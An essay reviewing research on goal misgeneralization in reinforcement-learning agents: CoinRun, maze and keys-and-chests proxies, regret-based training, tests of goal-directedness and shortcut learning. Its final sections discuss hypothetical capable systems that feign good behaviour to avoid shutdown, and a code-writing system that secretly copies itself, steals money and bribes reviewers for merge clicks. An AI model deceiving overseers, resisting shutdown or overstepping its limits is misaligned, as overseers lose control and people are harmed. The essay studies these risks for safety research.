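*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post, suggests that training might favour simple goals because more versions of the network pursue them. A goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves more of the network's other parameters free to vary. In a network with three parameters, for example, a goal that fixes one parameter leaves a surface of possible settings, and training is more likely to reach that surface than the line left by a goal that fixes two.

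The post presents this as a guess and proposes experiments that its writers had no time to run. Its CoinRun example is also weak, because it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which must be more complex because it contains the first goal. The relevant alternative is "go to the coin", which isn't obviously more complex than going to the end.

A reader of the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. In the model of colour and shape preferences by Brown and Young, order matters because learning slows down as the agent succeeds. The size of each update is proportional to

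(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

where v is the target's value, p is the probability that the agent reaches it, and τ is the setting that limits how far the value rises. With the fitted τ, an update is about a quarter as large when the agent already reaches the target 73% of the time as when it reaches it half the time. The feature that gains value fastest therefore uses up most of the learning, and little remains for other features that would have worked just as well. Without distractors, each stage of training approximates the smallest change to the model's ten numbers that gives the target its full value. The model covers only colours and shapes, so it can't predict whether an agent will prefer a place to an object.

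Frequency better explains the keys. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy reward. But keys-and-chests gives no reward for keys, so their frequency can matter only through the critic's estimates. Frequency doesn't explain the maze corner or the preference for yellow, because in training the agent reached the proxy and the reward at the same time.

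A lack of counterexamples can explain why a proxy survives training, but not why the agent learned that proxy rather than another goal. For example, training on yellow lines is consistent with both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines".

| Proxy | Simpler for the network? | More frequent than the reward? | Rarely contradicted in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right in CoinRun | Probably | Only if every step to the right counts | Yes |
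| The place by the end wall (CoinRun critic) | Possibly, as the wall is larger than the coin | No | Yes |
| The maze corner, with the cheese always there | Unclear | No | Yes |
| The upper right, with the cheese in a 5×5 region | Unclear | Possibly, as the mouse enters the region before it finds the cheese | The region, yes; the corner square, no |
| Yellow rather than the line shape | Probably, in very small images | No | Yes, but neither is shape |
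| Keys | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention the argument that agents favour colour because they observe it directly but have to learn shape. As the earlier experiments showed, though, colour doesn't always become the proxy, and the random seed can change the result.

### Is a corner simpler than a piece of cheese?

The maze results are hard to explain by simplicity. The mouse has to find a route through the corridors to reach either the corner or the cheese. The cheese is a distinct object, while the top-right square looks like any other open square, and its position in the image varies with the size of the maze.

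Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, offer three guesses about why maze agents learn to seek a location rather than the cheese. Position may be simpler and more efficient to learn, the cheese may not stand out enough, or the input may show position more clearly, as coordinates. The last guess fits poorly, since Procgen agents receive images, not coordinates. Poor visibility is plausible, because lines and gems often vanish when the program shrinks the image, and cheese may too.

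However, poor visibility can't explain the same proxy in the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. Their network receives separate grids for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The cheese is the only mark on its grid, and no grid marks the corner. Agents still learned to go to the corner when the cheese was nearly always there.

This may have happened because the cheese hardly varied. These mazes are all the same size, so if the cheese is always in the corner, its grid is identical at every step of training. The network can ignore that grid without losing any reward, but it has to respond to the walls and the mouse. A network can therefore leave a feature unused even when it is easy to detect. This explanation works less well for the Procgen mazes, where the cheese's position in the image changes with the size of the maze.

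Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of ease of detection more directly in a game called "cheese on a dish". A mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which usually lies on a dish in training. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are usually apart, and touching either one ends the level. When the network received one grid for the dish and one for the cheese, agents were fairly good at going to the cheese even if few training levels were distinguishing. Giving the network several identical copies of the dish grid made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

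The rules and rewards were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the form of the input affects which feature becomes the proxy. It doesn't show whether the order of learning or the number of possible settings is responsible, because extra copies should make the network's response to the dish grow faster, and they also give the network more ways to encode "go to the dish".

An agent can pursue more than one feature. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that some parts of the maze network push the mouse towards the cheese and others push it towards the corner, and that the mouse follows the stronger total push. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. They tried to explain the agents' choice of goals by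 subtle features of the environment, but say it was often "inexplicable".

### How a small average loss hides a large one

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied what happens when counterexamples are rare. In their formal setting, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards. In each distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than C in true reward.

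As an illustration, suppose that 2% of CoinRun training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always runs right earns the full 10 points in the other levels, but only 5 on average in these. Its average loss is

0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per level

so it scores 9.9 out of 10, although it loses 5 points in each distinguishing level on average. If training only gets within 0.1 points of the best possible average, it can leave this agent's proxy in place. (It doesn't have to. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, agents ran past it far less often.)

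The same reasoning underlies the first of the study's two main theorems, which concerns the margin ε described earlier. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce such a policy that afterwards falls more than βC short of the best return. With β = 1 and C = 0.4, for example, it loses more than 40% of the maximum possible reward.

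The alternative is to train against the worst case. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest average regret, over all possible mixes of levels, is as small as possible. We can imagine a second program, the adversary, that looks at the agent and then chooses the mix on which it has the most regret. For the right-running agent in the illustration, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels:

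| Share of distinguishing levels | Average loss per level |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5 |

An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.1 points of that, the agent loses at most 0.1 points on average in any level. The right-running agent loses 5 points in some levels, so this kind of training can't produce it, however rare those levels were at first. The second theorem shows that, in general, a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that only these policies have this property.

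The guarantee assumes that the trainer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, but nobody needs to know what the proxy is. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole level, which is true in the mazes but not in CoinRun, where the screen scrolls. For agents with a partial view, the researchers prove a weaker bound, because even the best policy may sometimes have to guess. If the adversary finds only an approximately worst mix of levels, the bound loosens in proportion to the shortfall.

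"Worst case" has to mean high regret rather than low return, because an adversary that selects for low return will choose levels that no agent can solve. When the team selected for low return in the corner mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The resulting agents couldn't play even ordinary levels well.

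### Looking for levels that contradict the proxy

The researchers tested these ideas in the corner mazes, the dish game and keys-and-chests. In the corner mazes, ordinary levels had the cheese in the top-left square, and distinguishing levels had it in a random open square. In keys-and-chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and distinguishing levels had 10. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

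They compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization** is the standard method. It draws new levels from a fixed mix.
- **Prioritized level replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels in which the agent seems to have high regret, and trains the agent only on those.
- **ACCEL** also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new versions if they produce high regret.

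In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more versions of distinguishing levels already in the store.

Both regret-based methods require a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, by solving the level, or used the highest return the agent had achieved there. Only the second approach is practical in games that a program can't easily solve.

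Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys-and-chests, and then played 256 distinguishing levels. With domain randomization, agents in the corner mazes and keys-and-chests pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% or more of training. In the dish game, with six copies of the dish grid, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner mazes, they all worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

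The agents that scored poorly still did well in ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy, so they had not simply lost their skills. In keys-and-chests, the proxy score was the average number of keys an agent carried.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should bring the agent closer to the best average. But with smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

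It is unclear why the corner mazes needed about 10% when CoinRun needed no more than 2%. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent often touches a moved coin by accident and can learn from the reward, while a mouse may need a long detour to find cheese away from its usual route. Differences in the games' images and training settings could also contribute.

### Where regret-based training failed

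The clearest failure was in keys-and-chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the agent's own best return to estimate regret. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. Its best return is about 1, so if it keeps opening one chest, its estimated regret is close to 0, but its true regret is about 2. The adversary is then unlikely to keep the level, even though the agent plays it badly.

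Agents are especially unlikely to open many chests by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were most misleading in the levels that mattered. The problem was smaller for prioritized level replay than for ACCEL, whose added ability to edit levels seems to have made the errors worse.

The adversary also can't select distinguishing levels if it never encounters any. In the main experiments, no method worked when training contained none. ACCEL did work in a further experiment where its changes to levels could move the cheese or swap the numbers of keys and chests. To program those changes, the researchers had to know which features of a level could vary, but they didn't have to know the proxy.

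The researchers took one corner-maze agent from each training condition and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Some agents that did well on average still failed to reach the cheese in certain positions.

### Recovering the coin without new rewards

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2023 that a CoinRun agent could learn to seek coins without such a reward. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two guesses at the reward, and a person picked one. An agent retrained on that guess collected clearly more moved coins than the ordinary agent.

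ACE started with ordinary training levels and information about which situations brought a reward. An agent then explored levels where the coin had been relocated, mostly moving right, and saved unlabelled images from the first 50 steps of each level. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE relies on diversification, which means looking for several explanations that fit the known rewards but differ on new data. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit ordinary levels equally well, but they imply different rewards when the coin is in the middle.

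The original rewards and unlabelled images of moved coins were enough to produce the right guess, which suggests that the ordinary agent's problem wasn't a lack of information about coins. But both guesses fit the original rewards, so a person had to identify the right one, which only required choosing between two example images. Without this choice, an agent trained on the average of both guesses collected fewer coins.

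ACE therefore assumes that the agent can access and train in the new kind of level before it has to perform there. The coin and the end of the level must be apart in the images ACE collects. One of its two guesses must be right, and a person must be able to recognize which one. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produces its guesses or whether it would do as well when more than two goals fit the training data.

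### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 Turbo instead of a person to correct a maze agent. They trained the agent for two thirds of a 75-million-step run, with the cheese in a limited region at the top right. They then showed the language model examples of the agent's play and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

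The researchers next recorded 158 runs in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs and chose the better one in each. It judged every pair in both orders because it tended to favour the run shown second. A separate network learned to predict these preferences, and its output replaced the game's reward for the rest of training. The agent continued training in the original mazes, where the cheese was still limited to one region.

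GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. The new reward improved the agent's results in mazes with randomly placed cheese for training regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, with the largest improvement at size 4. Mixing the new reward equally with the game's own reward gave no improvement for regions smaller than size 4.

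The new reward gave no improvement at size 1, even when it completely replaced the original. Nait El Barj and Sautory think it worked in larger regions by penalizing the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. At size 1, the cheese was in the corner in every training level, so that penalty could never apply.

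## Are these goals, or only shortcuts in what the agent sees?

We can know why an agent learns one proxy rather than another without knowing whether "goal" is the right word for it. A sceptic could say that a mouse running to a yellow gem has no goal and is only reacting to a few bright pixels.

This objection combines two separate questions: whether the agent's behaviour is goal-directed, and whether its target is only a surface feature of the image. Behaviour is goal-directed if we can predict it better by assuming a destination than by assuming a set of fixed reactions. An agent that finds its way around walls to whatever is bright in the red channel is goal-directed, even though its target is only a surface feature.

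*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an animal experiment that shows the difference between a shortcut and a goal. Rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Their use of an unintended cue is no reason to doubt that they were trying to get somewhere.

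### Telling a goal from a fixed reaction

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed the formal test of goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues later adopted. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. Which explanation works better depends on the system:

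- **A falling stone.** We could say that it wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a curved path. Newton's laws predict the curve directly.
- **A thermostat.** "Start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so either will do.
- **The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go.** It plays well even without searching through future moves. Describing its mechanism means listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words.

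Like the AlphaGo network, the Procgen agents have no memory and turn each image directly into action probabilities. They are certainly mechanisms, but describing them as having a goal could still be better.

The test starts with a trajectory, τ, which is a record of what the system observed and did. It then compares how well two families of explanations predict that record. A "device" follows a fixed table that gives an action for each situation it can recognize. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with some rate of error. Averaging over many possible devices gives the probability p_dev(τ), and averaging over many possible goals gives p_agt(τ). If both families are equally likely at the outset, then

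P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices could detect only the kind of cell directly in front of them and remember their last move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible tables. The method classified a system that ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, as a device. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, because the goals predicted its path about 940 times better than the devices did. It also classified as an agent a system that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36.

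Another system headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The test classified it as an agent only when changes of goal were allowed. Applying the test to the keys-and-chests agent would also require allowing for such changes, since that agent has a new target every time it picks up a key.

### What the gridworld result covers

Langosco and colleagues made the test part of their definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. They checked the definition on four kinds of trajectories in a 20×20 grid. The two middle columns show negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

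| Trajectory | Goals (−log p_agt) | Devices (−log p_dev) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Failed skills, mostly random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test therefore separates an agent that goes to the wrong place from one that isn't heading anywhere in particular. But the researchers constructed these trajectories by rule, not with a trained network, and designed the second kind to match what they had seen the maze agents do. A shortest path to a fixed square is goal-directed by construction, so the 0.9999 shows that the test can recognize such a path. Langosco and colleagues did not run the test on the Procgen agents, so the result doesn't show how a CoinRun or Maze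 agent would score.

They acknowledge that this would be difficult. It is hard to say in advance which goals to include and how likely each one is, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues had tried the method only in small gridworlds.

The result also depends on the choice of devices. In the grid, a device receives only the type of cell it is facing, so it can hardly explain a trip across the grid as well as a goal can. A fairer comparison for a Procgen agent would use devices that receive the whole image. But the trained network is itself a fixed rule applied to the whole image, so some device would always match its behaviour perfectly. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving longer descriptions less weight, which makes the result depend on how briefly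 each kind of explanation can describe the behaviour.

The set of possible goals can change the answer too. As an illustration, suppose that a system crosses an empty 20×20 grid in a straight line, moving right 19 times. Under the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used, the devices together give this run a probability of about 1 in 1,540. A goal on the last square gives it a probability of 1 in 20, after averaging over error rates, but that has to be divided by the number of possible goals:

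| Possible goals | Probability of the run, given a goal | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 80 | 95% |
| 400 (every square) | 1 in 8,000 | 16% |

The system behaves the same way in both rows. A tendency to move right is therefore a borderline case, like the thermostat. The result for the CoinRun agent might depend on choices the experimenter makes before watching it play.

The maze agents are a clearer case, because their detours left and down count against a simple rule about directions. A wall-following device is a stronger alternative explanation, since it would eventually reach every square in these mazes, which have no loops. But it would take the same turn at a fork wherever the cheese was, while the choice made by the agent that Mini and colleagues studied depended on how far the cheese was from the corner and from the fork. That agent would probably be classified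 as goal-directed under most reasonable choices of goals and devices.

Later work has not settled how to measure goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far a system optimizes a goal rather than classifying it as an agent or a device, which suits borderline cases better. Xu and Rivera examine the inside of the policy as well as its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that approaches like theirs have trouble identifying where goal-directedness begins, and concludes that nobody can measure it objectively. Orseau and colleagues had already called their own probability subjective.

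### Does a goal require an internal search?

Some researchers use a stricter standard, under which a system has an objective only if it explicitly represents one and searches internally for actions or plans that score well on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

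Barnett had designed keys-and-chests to produce a mesa-optimizer. In a later post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argued that a simple network trained on the game would only be applying a heuristic. For example, it could follow a wall until a key came into sight and then move towards the key. An observer might mistakenly think that it was comparing plans by how many keys they would yield.

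One reader replied in the comments that goal misgeneralization is enough to support the argument for risk, whether or not the system searches internally. The reader added that the remedies might still depend on the difference, because a tool designed to find an objective stored in the network's weights could miss a network that runs on heuristics. Another commenter thought the most worrying models probably do search internally in some sense, but was unsure.

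The first reader's view seems right for the game results. An agent that passes a chest to fetch a useless key loses the same reward whether it planned the trip or followed a habit. Evidence from inside the networks doesn't settle whether the agents plan, either. The maze network has channels that track the cheese, so it represents a possible target, but it could do that without comparing routes.

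### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training examples but fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use position, and when the researchers put the objects elsewhere, it did no better than guessing.

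By this definition, every proxy in CoinRun, Maze and keys-and-chests is a shortcut. Moving right works in new CoinRun levels but fails when the coin is placed elsewhere. But the definition is too broad to support the sceptic, because it covers any rule that fails in this way, including a sophisticated plan with the wrong aim. The sceptic needs the narrower idea of a perceptual shortcut, which is reliance on a surface feature of the image that happens to predict success in training.

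In reinforcement learning, "shortcut" can also mean exploiting a loophole in the reward. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The CoinRun agent is different because its reward was correct and it still learned to pass the coin by.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a reason to take the sceptic seriously. In 1903, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. They propose the same caution for machine learning, that we shouldn't credit a network with a higher ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. For the game agents, this means first testing how much of the behaviour the simplest cue explains.

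Animals also show a training-order effect similar to the one Brown and Young found in their mazes. In what psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second cue predicts it equally well.

### Game agents that read the scoreboard

Reinforcement learning agents can also learn perceptual shortcuts. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) use the term "observational overfitting" for agents that come to depend on parts of the image unrelated to how the game works.

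The main example is an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog* and earned reward for moving right through 47 training levels. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures. The clouds and textures slide backwards as the character advances, so they indicate how far it has come.

Maps like these can mislead, so the researchers ran two further checks. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points, presumably by learning what to do at each moment of each level. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Scores typically varied by about 40 points between runs.

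Song and colleagues describe what such an agent sees as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the true state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part of the image that means the same in every level, such as platforms and monsters. The function g_θ produces the part whose meaning changes from level to level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one picture. In a simple control problem with a single training level, they show that a policy can depend on either part, or on any mixture of the two, and do equally well.

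Training on more levels helps with this kind of problem, because a cue stops being useful when its meaning changes between levels. Guillet, Wilson and colleagues showed a related effect with a simulated pendulum in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agents received the three measurements they needed, plus redundant ones whose relation to those three changed from level to level. Agents trained on one level used both kinds of measurement. A network trained to imitate 12 of these agents, each from a different level, relied only on the three needed measurements. Much of the improvement appeared with as few as four agents.

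The proxies in CoinRun and Maze are different because they hold in every training level. The end wall belongs to f, since it marks the coin's location in all of them, however many there are. Another difference is that the Sonic agent had the right goal, because its reward was for moving right. Its shortcut affected how it got through a level, and it lost skill when the level changed, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill but went to the wrong place.

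### Sorting the proxies

Langosco and colleagues name four varieties of goal misgeneralization. They correspond closely to four kinds of thing that an agent can pursue:

| What the agent pursues | Examples | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| An image feature | Yellow objects, key icons on the screen | Observation ambiguity (for yellow) |
| A place | The maze corner, the spot by the end wall (CoinRun critic) | Location proxy |
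| A direction of movement | Moving right in CoinRun | Directional proxy |
| A useful object | Keys | Instrumental goal |

The case for calling a proxy a perceptual shortcut is strongest for image features and weakest for directions and useful objects.

### Colours and icons

The best example of a perceptual shortcut is the preference for yellow gems, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced partly to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Changing an object's colour could also affect how well the agents moved. Some navigated less well when they had to choose between a yellow gem and a blue line, as we would expect if their navigation also depended on raw colour values.

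The best argument against calling these behaviors shortcuts is that the test has no right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues say a good test under changed conditions needs one. But this argument doesn't apply to an agent that tracks only the green channel, since its designers are unlikely to have wanted that. Such an agent can still be goal-directed, since it reaches an object far sooner than it would by moving randomly.

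The key icons at the edge of the screen are almost as good an example, since only their appearance could attract the agent. But the agent may chase them because it mistakes them for keys, rather than because it pursues only key-shaped pixels. Similarly, we would still say that a trout that takes an angler's fly was hunting insects, even though its way of recognizing them is crude.

### Places

Places are less like typical shortcuts for the maze agents than the star and moon pictures make them seem. The star and moon network relied on position, but it connected every pixel directly to its next layer. The maze agents have convolutional networks, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design rules out the shortcut. Later layers can still use position, but not as easily as the star and moon network could.

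The corner of a Procgen maze also has no distinctive look or fixed position in the image for an agent to react to, and agents that received grids instead of pictures learned to seek the corner too. The agent may still use a perceptual shortcut to locate the corner, such as a simple cue to the maze's outline like where the surrounding block of solid wall begins. But it would still have to find a route there.

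The CoinRun critic, by contrast, predicts reward from an image, much as a classifier predicts a label. Its estimate stays high at the end of a level even when the coin is missing, and "perceptual shortcut" describes this well. The agents-and-devices test doesn't apply to the critic on its own because the critic takes no actions.

### A direction

The CoinRun actor relies on visual cues to avoid saws and enemies, and *Understanding RL Vision* suggests that simple visual shortcuts are enough for this. One could argue that the actor also moves right in response to something in the image, such as the scenery that usually lies ahead.

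The main evidence against the proxy being only a visual shortcut is that the agent always went through the permeable wall, although the end wall is the most obvious visual sign of where the coin should be. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers said that the proxy was in the agent's actions and that no simple feature of its input corresponded to it.

Moving right isn't a good example of a goal, because a fixed reaction describes it about as well. A level where the agent had to go left for a while to move forward would help distinguish the two. An agent heading for the far end should take the detour, while one that simply presses right should get stuck. But an agent might also get stuck because it never needed to go left in training.

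### Keys

An agent has to recognize keys by their appearance, and "go to the nearest thing that looks like a key" is a simple rule. This and the icons make the best case for calling key-collecting a perceptual shortcut.

But keys in training helped the agent earn reward because they let it open chests, whereas grass in a photograph doesn't make an animal a cow. The agent also correctly identified the surplus keys in the test levels as keys. Its error was to collect more than it could use, and a single key's appearance doesn't show whether it is needed.

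Agents that received grids instead of images hoarded keys too, so sharper vision would probably not have cured the original agent.

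## Does anything in the record reach beyond the game?

An agent that collects keys it can't use has gone beyond its task, but only within the maze. Whether any of these agents went further depends on which of at least four meanings of "beyond" we use.

| What the agent goes beyond | Behaviour that would count | Have experimenters seen it in these games? |
|---|---|---|
| The playfield, to the rest of the screen | Trying to reach something in the display | Yes: the key icons |
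| Usefulness to the task | Pursuing a means that no longer helps | Yes: spare keys, and the blue key in Heist without locks |
| The training stage that taught a preference | Keeping the preference after training on a new target | Yes, in the mazes of Brown and Young |
| The environment | Interfering with the reward mechanism, influencing the people who run the agent, or avoiding being switched off or changed | No |

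Worries about advanced AI mostly concern the behaviour in the last row. Langosco and colleagues don't report it in their agents, and neither do Armstrong, Mini, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, or the Cape Town thesis on Heist.

An agent that heads towards the icons hasn't discovered something outside the maze. A person sees the maze and the display of information about it as separate things, but the network receives both as pixels in one image, and it didn't learn to tell them apart in training.

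Preferences that outlast their training stage matter more, because developers train the most advanced AI systems in stages. Brown and Young list pre-training on text, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback and from checkable answers. Developers intend some of these stages to shape a system's values. In the mazes, however, only an attraction to certain colours and shapes carried over, and every test used the same kind of maze.

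### What a Procgen agent could show

No Procgen agent has acted on anything outside its game, but we learn little from this because none of them could have. The standard agent has no memory. The image it receives doesn't show the reward, the experimenter or the computer that runs the program, and the agent's moves affect only the level.

Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Let H be the hypothesis that this kind of training gives a system aims that extend beyond its environment whenever the system is able to have them. Let N be the observation that no Procgen agent acted on such an aim. Then

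P(H | N) / P(not H | N) = [P(N | H) / P(N | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

These agents couldn't act outside the game, so N is almost certain whether H is true or false. The first ratio on the right is therefore close to 1, and the observation barely changes the odds on H.

The CoinRun agent dodges saws and monsters, and it keeps the level going by running past the coin. Both habits look a little like self-preservation, but they have simpler explanations. A character that dies can't reach the coin, so training rewarded dodging. Running past the coin prolongs the level only because the agent is heading somewhere else, and in training the agent touched the coin and ended the level whenever it could.

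The agents also lack what they would need to hide a goal from their trainers. Theorists have proposed three conditions for this deception: the system must have a goal that extends past the next training update, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the selection to end. An agent that can't remember the previous image is very unlikely to meet any of them.

An experimenter could, for example, add a switch to the maze that changes the score or stops the program. Adding it only at test time would achieve little, since the agent would have no way of knowing what the switch did. The agent would have to learn the switch's effect in training without being rewarded for using it. None of the Procgen experiments included anything like this.

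### Are spare keys a small case of resource-seeking?

Key-hoarding may bring to mind a well-known argument about advanced AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which an agent with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to survive, keep its goals intact, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources, because these make many different final goals easier to achieve.

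The keys fit this argument poorly. An agent that wanted keys to open chests would stop collecting them once it had enough, but the hoarding agent keeps collecting. The argument also concerns resources that serve many goals, such as money or computing power, and keys only open chests.

A more favourable interpretation is that the agent takes spare keys as insurance. If it can't tell how many chests are left, an extra key might be useful. That would be closer to resource-seeking. But the whole maze is visible, so the agent could in principle count the chests.

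To test whether an agent treats tokens as a means or collects them out of fixed habit, one could train it on mazes where the same token opens chests in some levels and gates in others, with a sign on the screen showing which. In some test levels, the sign would show that tokens do nothing. An agent that treats tokens as a means should collect fewer of them there, and perhaps more when the sign is missing. An agent with a fixed habit should collect about the same number every time.

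A game with shields produced almost the same behaviour as the game with keys. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but when a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappeared. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often used its shields to destroy all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

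The shield agent had more opportunity to learn the right goal than the keys agent. It ate some apples in training and got points for them, but never for a shield. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

In both games, having more of something nearly always helped during training, so the agent had little reason to learn when to stop. An agent could learn to keep acquiring money or computing power in the same way, without planning to gain power. Drexler calls a tendency towards such subgoals a "tropism" when it arises from local incentives without an agent planning it. The word fits the keys only loosely, because Drexler applies it to whole systems, such as an economy. Collecting spare keys therefore resembles resource-seeking in how it may arise, but it isn't an example of an agent working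 out that resources would serve its goals.

### The games as a warning

Langosco and colleagues' experiments establish that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, even if it comes from a cartoon platform game like CoinRun. They also draw a second conclusion, which needs further argument.

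Langosco and colleagues also conclude that this would matter much more in a highly capable system. A system that loses its skills in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills and has the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. It might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because doing so would help it achieve its goal. This argument builds on earlier theoretical work about systems that learn goals of their own.

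They also argue that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. They use evolution as an example. It selected people for reproducing, but people generally care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

To make the argument, Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but it knows that its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so for now it behaves well. Both act identically in training, so even a perfectly correct reward gives them the same score.

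Shah and colleagues' longest example is a hypothetical system that writes software. Human programmers approve its work by clicking a "merge" button, and the system learns to pursue the clicks rather than good software. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the system learns more about the world and its own situation, it finds that it can secretly run copies of itself, steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues expect that this particular story won't happen as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

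The games support only the beginning of that story, where training leaves the goal undetermined. They don't show a system learning about its overseers or planning to get around them. Whether those later parts would happen depends on what more capable systems can do, and on whether such a system would keep its proxy goal once it understood how that goal differed from the intended one.
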